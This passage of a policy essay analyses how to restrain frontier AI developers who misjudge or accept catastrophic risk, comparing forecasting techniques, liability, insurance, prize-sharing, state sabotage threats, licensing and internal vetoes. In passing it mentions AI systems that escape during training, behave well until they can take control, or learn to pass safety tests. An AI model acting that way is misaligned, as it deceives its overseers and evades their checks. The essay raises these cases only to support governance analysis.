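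A careful developer would put the chance that at least one of the other four is reckless at 34%. In the race model, restraint stays rational up to a 21% chance of a reckless rival at C = 2 and up to a 69% chance at C = 4, so at 34% it would be rational only at C = 4. The comparison is rough because the model has only two sides. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make restraint rational in fewer cases.

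The 41% is too high if developers tend to judge alike. If all five always made the same decision, the chance of any going ahead would be only 10%. But if one went ahead, all five would, leaving no careful developer at the frontier to raise the alarm or show that a safer method works.

The estimate is also too high if only some of the five developers could cause a catastrophe. With two such developers, the chance that at least one is reckless falls to 19%. It stays that low only while the others remain behind, and a weaker company could catch up by stealing a stronger one's model.

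Finally, leaders don't always decide alone. If colleagues or a board would stop a reckless leader half the time, each company's chance of going ahead would fall from 10% to 5%, and the chance that at least one does would fall from 41% to 23%. AI companies' boards probably aren't that effective. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Formally dismissing a chief executive may therefore not be enough, although the board hadn't accused Altman of taking a step that might kill everyone, and the outcome might have been different if it had.

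Colleagues can also push a careful leader toward danger, as Kennedy's military chiefs did during the Cuban missile crisis. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational actor but acknowledge that politicians also compete with each other at home. An American government facing an election within four years may make choices that harm the country in the long run. Similarly, a company's directors may each have sensible reasons for replacing a chief executive who pauses development, so the company behaves recklessly although nobody in it is irrational.

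### A working rule

The 10% is an assumption. Malmendier and Tate classified a larger share of chief executives as overconfident for keeping stock options too long, but that is far less serious than risking one's life. Even a much lower figure would matter. If five developers each had a 2% chance of going ahead regardless of the risk, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one did.

A reasonable working rule is to assume that developers pursue their aims sensibly, but not that they share one's own estimate or fear of the danger. Each should be assigned at least a 10% chance of going ahead whatever the danger to itself, until its conduct justifies a different figure. That figure should be lower for a developer that accepts outside checks and supports limits that would restrict it as much as its rivals, and much higher for one that dismisses the danger and refuses both. Any safeguard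 that a single company could defeat should be judged by the chance that at least one of them is reckless.

Whether a developer loses more by needlessly suspecting its rival or by wrongly trusting it depends on how bad the developer thinks a catastrophe would be. In the race model, with payoffs in units of a safe win, suppose that C = 4 and the rival has only a 10% chance of being reckless. Pausing is then worth 0.42 and racing 0.17, so a developer that races out of needless suspicion loses 0.25. If the rival instead has a 90% chance of being reckless, a developer that pauses out of misplaced trust loses only 0.09. When C = 2, needless suspicion loses the developer 0.03 and misplaced trust 0.16. Racing out of suspicion can also provoke the rival to race, in which case a developer for whom C = 4 ends up with −0.18 instead of 0.42.

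People who write safeguards for everyone else must choose how much recklessness to assume. If they assume too much, they may delay medicines and economic growth that a careful industry would have delivered safely, and some people will die because of the delay. They may also persuade developers that their rivals are too irrational to be trusted to keep to a pause. If they assume too little, they may leave the decision to the one developer whom fear doesn't restrain, and they would have no chance to correct the rule after a catastrophe.

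## What restrains people whom their own danger does not?

When a developer's own danger doesn't restrain him, others can try to correct his beliefs, change what he stands to gain or lose, or take the decision away from him. A remedy that works on someone who misjudges the risk may fail on someone who accepts it, feels trapped by rivals, or doesn't act on what he believes.

### Correcting the estimate

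A developer who underrates the danger could take what psychologists call the outside view, which means starting from how often similar plans have worked rather than from the details of his own. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects cost about 45% more on average than their planners estimated, so a rail planner with no special evidence should add about that much to the budget, however sound the plan looks.

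Researchers taught this method, among others, to volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world politics. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the tournament's forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and that training reduced this further. But these volunteers answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right. AI developers get no such feedback about catastrophe. They can also choose what to compare superintelligence with, and it looks fairly safe when compared with earlier software but very dangerous when compared with the arrival of a more capable species.

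In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise to make doubts easier to voice. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence more than listing pros and cons did. The experiment didn't test whether their judgment improved, and an exercise that lowers confidence in every plan will discourage some good ones.

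Developers could also ask for risk estimates from people who have no product to defend, but those people disagree enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports an eight-week debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. A developer with a break-even risk of 10% would have made the same decision before and after the debate, whichever group he belonged to.

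None of these methods restrains a person who accepts the risk, because they correct mistakes and he may not have made one. If his break-even risk is 25% and a perfectly accurate panel of forecasters confirms his estimate of 20%, he goes ahead more confidently. He would stop only if the panel's figure were above 25% or if he found he had overrated the gains. A premortem on the cure for aging might therefore influence him more than one on the AI system.

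Better estimates don't free a developer from competition either. They may help someone who already thinks he should stop, but he mainly needs a way to make himself do it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of plans that specify what a person will do when a particular situation arises, and found that such plans had a medium to large effect on whether people reached their goals. A developer could decide beforehand which test result will make him halt training. However, most of the goals in these studies were personal, such as exercising, and keeping to the plan didn't put anyone behind a competitor.

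### Liability and the judgment-proof firm

Economists usually suggest making people pay for the harm they cause. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers who fail to take reasonable care. But a firm can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The law can take only the $30,000, so that person treats the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of harm.

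For AI the gap could be much wider. Suppose a firm worth 100 might cause an accident with a loss of 10,000. The firm can bear at most 1% of that loss. If a precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%, society should be willing to spend up to 500 on it. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But because it can lose only 100, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 5, so it will spend no more than that.

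Negligence rules do slightly better, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. A firm that takes the precaution escapes the whole 10% chance of losing 100, so it will spend up to 10 on it. This is one reason Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability for AI. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can argue that good safety practice protects the firm from ruin. But the firm will still spend at most a fiftieth of what the precaution is worth to society.

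Liability can make a firm more reckless once it expects to lose everything. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the court's decision. Since it will probably go bankrupt anyway, it has little to lose from another gamble, and racing harder toward superintelligence might earn enough to save it. He warns that fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own systems, because a record of known risks helps the people who sue them. Outsiders depend on those companies for much of what they know about the dangers.

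Liability also works badly on developers who underestimate the risk, because they don't expect to cause an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it might drive out the more realistic companies and leave those that most irrationally think their models are safe.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so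 each victim receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. Nobody could pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but a large AI company could pay these damages.

The example leaves out how often a dangerous deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a company expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and courts would have to award $20 billion in each case to make up the difference. Under current doctrine, courts also generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. Weil thinks legislatures could change these rules. Juries would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but he argues that regulators would too, and would know less than a jury that has seen how a system failed.

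A more basic problem is that the scheme depends on near misses. An AI system that behaves well until it can take control would give a court nothing to punish. Weil accepts this, and in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he also conceded that companies might learn to eliminate small failures without doing much to prevent the large one. He would reduce the problem by making damages depend on how closely the small harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, but a court would need to know a great deal about the system to judge that.

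### Someone else's estimate

Unlike ordinary liability, compulsory insurance replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with that of an insurer, who loses money if the estimate is too low. Even a developer who thinks his system is perfectly safe would have to convince the insurer. If the firm worth 100 has to buy full cover for the loss of 10,000, a fair premium is 1,000 at a 10% risk and 500 at 5%. The firm can't afford either, so it can't operate until it persuades an insurer that the risk is below 1%. Weil wants the required cover to increase with the model's dangerous capabilities.

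Firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause won't voluntarily buy enough insurance. Shavell calculates that 70% of the premium for a person with $30,000 would cover losses he would never have had to bear. But requiring insurance helps only if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. If they can't, full cover removes the firm's last reason to take care. Shavell imagines an electric company worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If cutting back on inspections doesn't affect its premium, the company may cut back, since the insurer will pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

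Insurers may refuse to cover AI catastrophes, because they have no past losses from which to calculate a premium and usually insist on a limit to what they pay. Those that do cover them have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim after everyone had died. Insurance can restrain AI developers from causing disasters that people survive, but it reduces the risk of extinction only as far as the same precautions prevent both.

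### Can a penalty deter someone whom death does not?

A penalty such as a fine can deter a developer who is willing to risk his life. It doesn't have to be worse than death, because it can be certain while death is only a possibility, and because the danger has already cancelled most of his expected gain. If he counts success as 1 and catastrophe as a loss of 3, going ahead at a 20% risk of catastrophe has an expected value of only 0.2. He then does better to stop if going ahead requires him to give up anything worth more than 0.2 in advance.

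The penalty must be larger if he may escape it. With a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, he would have to lose something worth more than 2, twice his whole gain from success, and he might not own that much.

Research on crime also suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more reliably than its severity. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin finds good evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters people, but little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences does. Most of this research concerns street crime. A review of studies of corporate crime by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) found that combinations of measures tended to reduce offending, while the evidence for single measures was less clear. The head of an AI company is easier to find than a burglar, but it may be much harder to establish whether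 the company has broken a safety rule.

Penalties also have to take away something the developer values. A billionaire who wants to cure aging or be remembered may not care about a fine. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who wouldn't be deterred by losing their assets. Ramakrishnan proposes making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. A founder might care even more about losing control of the company than about either of these.

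### Tan's two remedies

Tan proposes that developers put up collateral before deploying AGI and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The earlier example of Tan's race assumed an 80% chance that AGI is safe, an investment of 1, and a loss of 20 to each player in a catastrophe. In that example, a player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth 1.25, while someone who weighed both players' losses would wait until it was worth 11.25.

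Tan finds that a penalty of 40, twice one player's loss, closes this gap. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the loss from global ruin, but smaller penalties would still help. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75.

The formula requires a larger penalty than necessary. It applies the penalty only when AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time, but in Tan's description the developer loses the collateral for any uncertified deployment, whether or not harm follows. If the loss is certain, a penalty of 8 deters him as much as a penalty of 40 that he pays one time in five, which is another form of Nagin's point about certainty. The smaller penalty is still a very large sum, and Tan warns that a player might gladly give it up to dominate the world.

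Tan's second remedy is to share the prize. With the same numbers, if the follower receives about 44% of it, neither player wants to go first until the prize is worth 11.25. With an equal split, neither ever gains by going first, because the leader bears the cost of the investment and gets no more than the follower. Companies could promise to share through a windfall clause, a commitment to give away profits above a certain level. But the winner would have to keep the promise after gaining enough power to break it.

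Prize-sharing works much better on a developer who is trapped by competition than on one who trusts himself more than his rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and the players split it equally. One player thinks his AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and his rival's only 80%. He values leading at 1.8 − 2 − 1 = −1.2 and following at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, so he still wants to lead. He is no longer racing for a larger share of the prize, and a worse catastrophe would make him more eager to lead.

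Both remedies also need outside monitoring, which can add danger near the end of a race. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from AGI, Tan expects the leader to take its time. But if inspectors report that the leader is close, a rival may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Tan therefore wants monitoring combined with prize-sharing. And although a government could require companies to post collateral, no authority could collect it from the United States or China.

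### Threats between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, suggests that states can restrain each other. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by hacking it and, if necessary, by bombing it. Since each state knows this, none should try. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says that it already exists to some extent.

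Unlike the appeal to self-interest, the threat of sabotage doesn't require the racing state to fear AI. In the race between two equal countries, one that sees no danger in AI can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the other pauses. If racing also brings a 39% chance that the other side wrecks its project and puts it out of the race, racing no longer improves its chance of winning. So the threat can restrain leaders who misjudge or accept the danger of AI, as long as they take the danger of sabotage seriously.

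It does rely on rationality in other ways. The threatening state has to think superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. A government that shares LeCun's view of AI would not. The racing state has to prefer backing down to fighting. Japan's leaders in 1941 attacked a stronger opponent because they thought giving way would slowly ruin the country. A government that believes whoever wins AI wins everything might likewise fight rather than accept sabotage.

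Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats would keep the peace. Progress in AI is harder to measure than missile numbers, and a state could protect its computing or spread it over many sites. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold stresses in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a real breakthrough or report one that hadn't happened. Even a 5% annual chance of an attack based on a false alarm would add up to a 40% chance over ten years. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answer that a threat can restrain a rival even when nobody has settled exactly what would trigger it.

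That is true of many threats, but vagueness helps most when both sides are cautious. An overconfident leader will assume that he has not yet crossed an unclear line. And because the threat applies only when a state pulls far ahead, it does not restrain two states that build dangerous systems at a similar pace.

### Taking the decision away

In September 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. The company complained to her superiors, but it couldn't sell the drug without approval. By the end of 1961 doctors had discovered that thalidomide damages unborn children. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with deformities, but only a few of them in the United States, where the company had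 given out samples.

Kelsey didn't have to find out whether the company was overconfident, greedy or afraid of its competitors. A licence forbids an activity until an outsider approves it, so it works in all three cases, provided that the outsider judges well and can enforce the decision. An approved drug rarely endangers people who don't take it, but an AI system might escape during training, so AI developers would need a licence before training and internal use as well as before release.

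Governments could also limit the computing power that developers use. The most advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers, and large data centers are hard to hide, so inspectors could check compliance more easily than a company's intentions. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much effective computing power after two years. Amodei prefers to forbid models above a given level of capability until they have suitable safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a rule tracks the danger better, but it depends on tests that a capable system might learn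 to pass.

His proposal for a US law would also place independent assessors inside companies, with the same access as employees, and would let a regulator ban a release. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors. The assessors could see a near miss that a company would prefer to forget, and might notice a leader ignoring a test result he had promised to act on. But they would restrain such a leader only if someone could act on their findings.

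### What the law allows in late 2026

Few laws give anyone that power over AI. The European Union's AI Act, which comes closest, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and to make them restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Commission can't stop a company from training a model in California. China makes providers of public chatbots pass a security assessment and register before release, though its officials have focused mostly on political content.

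In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse and to adopt protocols against dangerous behavior by their models, as Ramakrishnan notes. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law requires a licence. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering. Such laws may still help by making failures public, and if a company breaks its published protocol, people who sue it can use that as evidence.

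*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes private certifiers that the government would authorize and oversee. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection should appeal to a company that takes lawsuits seriously, but it is worth little to developers who are sure their models will do no harm. They therefore have the least reason to join, even though they most need an outside check.

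### Vetoes inside the company

Boards, staff and investors can sometimes stop a leader without any new law. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Employees who own shares, admire their leader or believe that a rival would be worse may encourage the leader to continue.

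An internal veto is stronger when outsiders protect it. In October 2025, when OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. A leader who controls the votes is harder to restrain. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta, so neither its investors nor its directors can overrule him for long. A board can correct a leader's overconfidence or make him act on his own belief, but it faces the same competition he does, so sensible directors may agree to continue if stopping would give a rival the lead.

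### Who restrains the restrainers?

An official with the power to stop AI projects could halt all but a favored one, and so might end up choosing who controls superintelligence. Splitting the power among several bodies reduces this danger and the chance that one official's mistake lets a dangerous system through, but it also makes good projects easier to block. Suppose three reviewers judge independently and any one of them can block a system. If each misses a dangerous system 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If each also wrongly refuses 10% of safe systems, together they will block 27%.

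Companies may instead capture the regulator. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, after which one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok responds to the general charge of capture by arguing that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. His point makes a quick takeover of the rules less likely, but assessors who spend years inside a company are exposed to slow capture. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the bank's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem in AI, where many independent testers used to work for the companies they test, and may still have friends there and own shares.

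Regulators can be as overconfident as anyone else. When Greenspan was a regulator, his confidence that banks would look after themselves left them with less supervision. Regulators can also be too cautious. Weil argues that strict rules almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal. He would rather make developers pay for risk than have officials write rules for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan argues that this same ignorance is why outsiders need the power to investigate before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages.

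The hardest objection is that a national regulator can't restrain rivals abroad. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of going ahead whatever the danger. A regulator that stops nine out of ten such attempts reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 41% to about 5%. If one of the five is in a country that the regulator can't reach, the chance falls only to 13.5%, and most of the remaining risk comes from that developer. National law still removes most of the danger in this example. But the developers it restrains will complain that they are losing to the foreign one, and the risk will return if the government responds by relaxing the rules.

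| Remedy | Misjudges the risk | Accepts the risk | Trapped by rivals | Fails to act on his belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, premortems, independent estimates | Helps if he listens | Helps only if the risk exceeds his break-even risk or the gains shrink | No help | Little help without a plan fixed in advance |
| Liability after the harm | Weak, since he expects no harm | Weak if the harm exceeds what he can pay | Helps if rivals are liable too | Weak, since the cost is distant |
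| Damages for near misses | Helps after the first case | Helps if near misses are common | Helps if rivals are liable too | Helps after the first case |
| Compulsory insurance or collateral | Strong if insurers or certifiers judge well | Strong if the cost is certain and large enough | Helps if rivals pay too | Strong, since he must pay in advance |
| Sharing the prize | Weak if he trusts himself most | Helps by reducing his gain | Strong if the winner keeps the promise | Little help |
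| Threat of sabotage by another state | Helps if he believes the threat | Helps unless backing down looks as bad | Helps if it restrains both sides | May force him to stop |
| Veto by a board, staff or investors | Helps if they see the risk and can overrule him | Helps if they don't share his values | Weak, since they face the same rivals | Strong if they can overrule him |
| Licence, computing limit or outside assessor with power to stop work | Strong if the regulator judges well | Strong if he can't evade it | Strong only if it covers his rivals | Strong |
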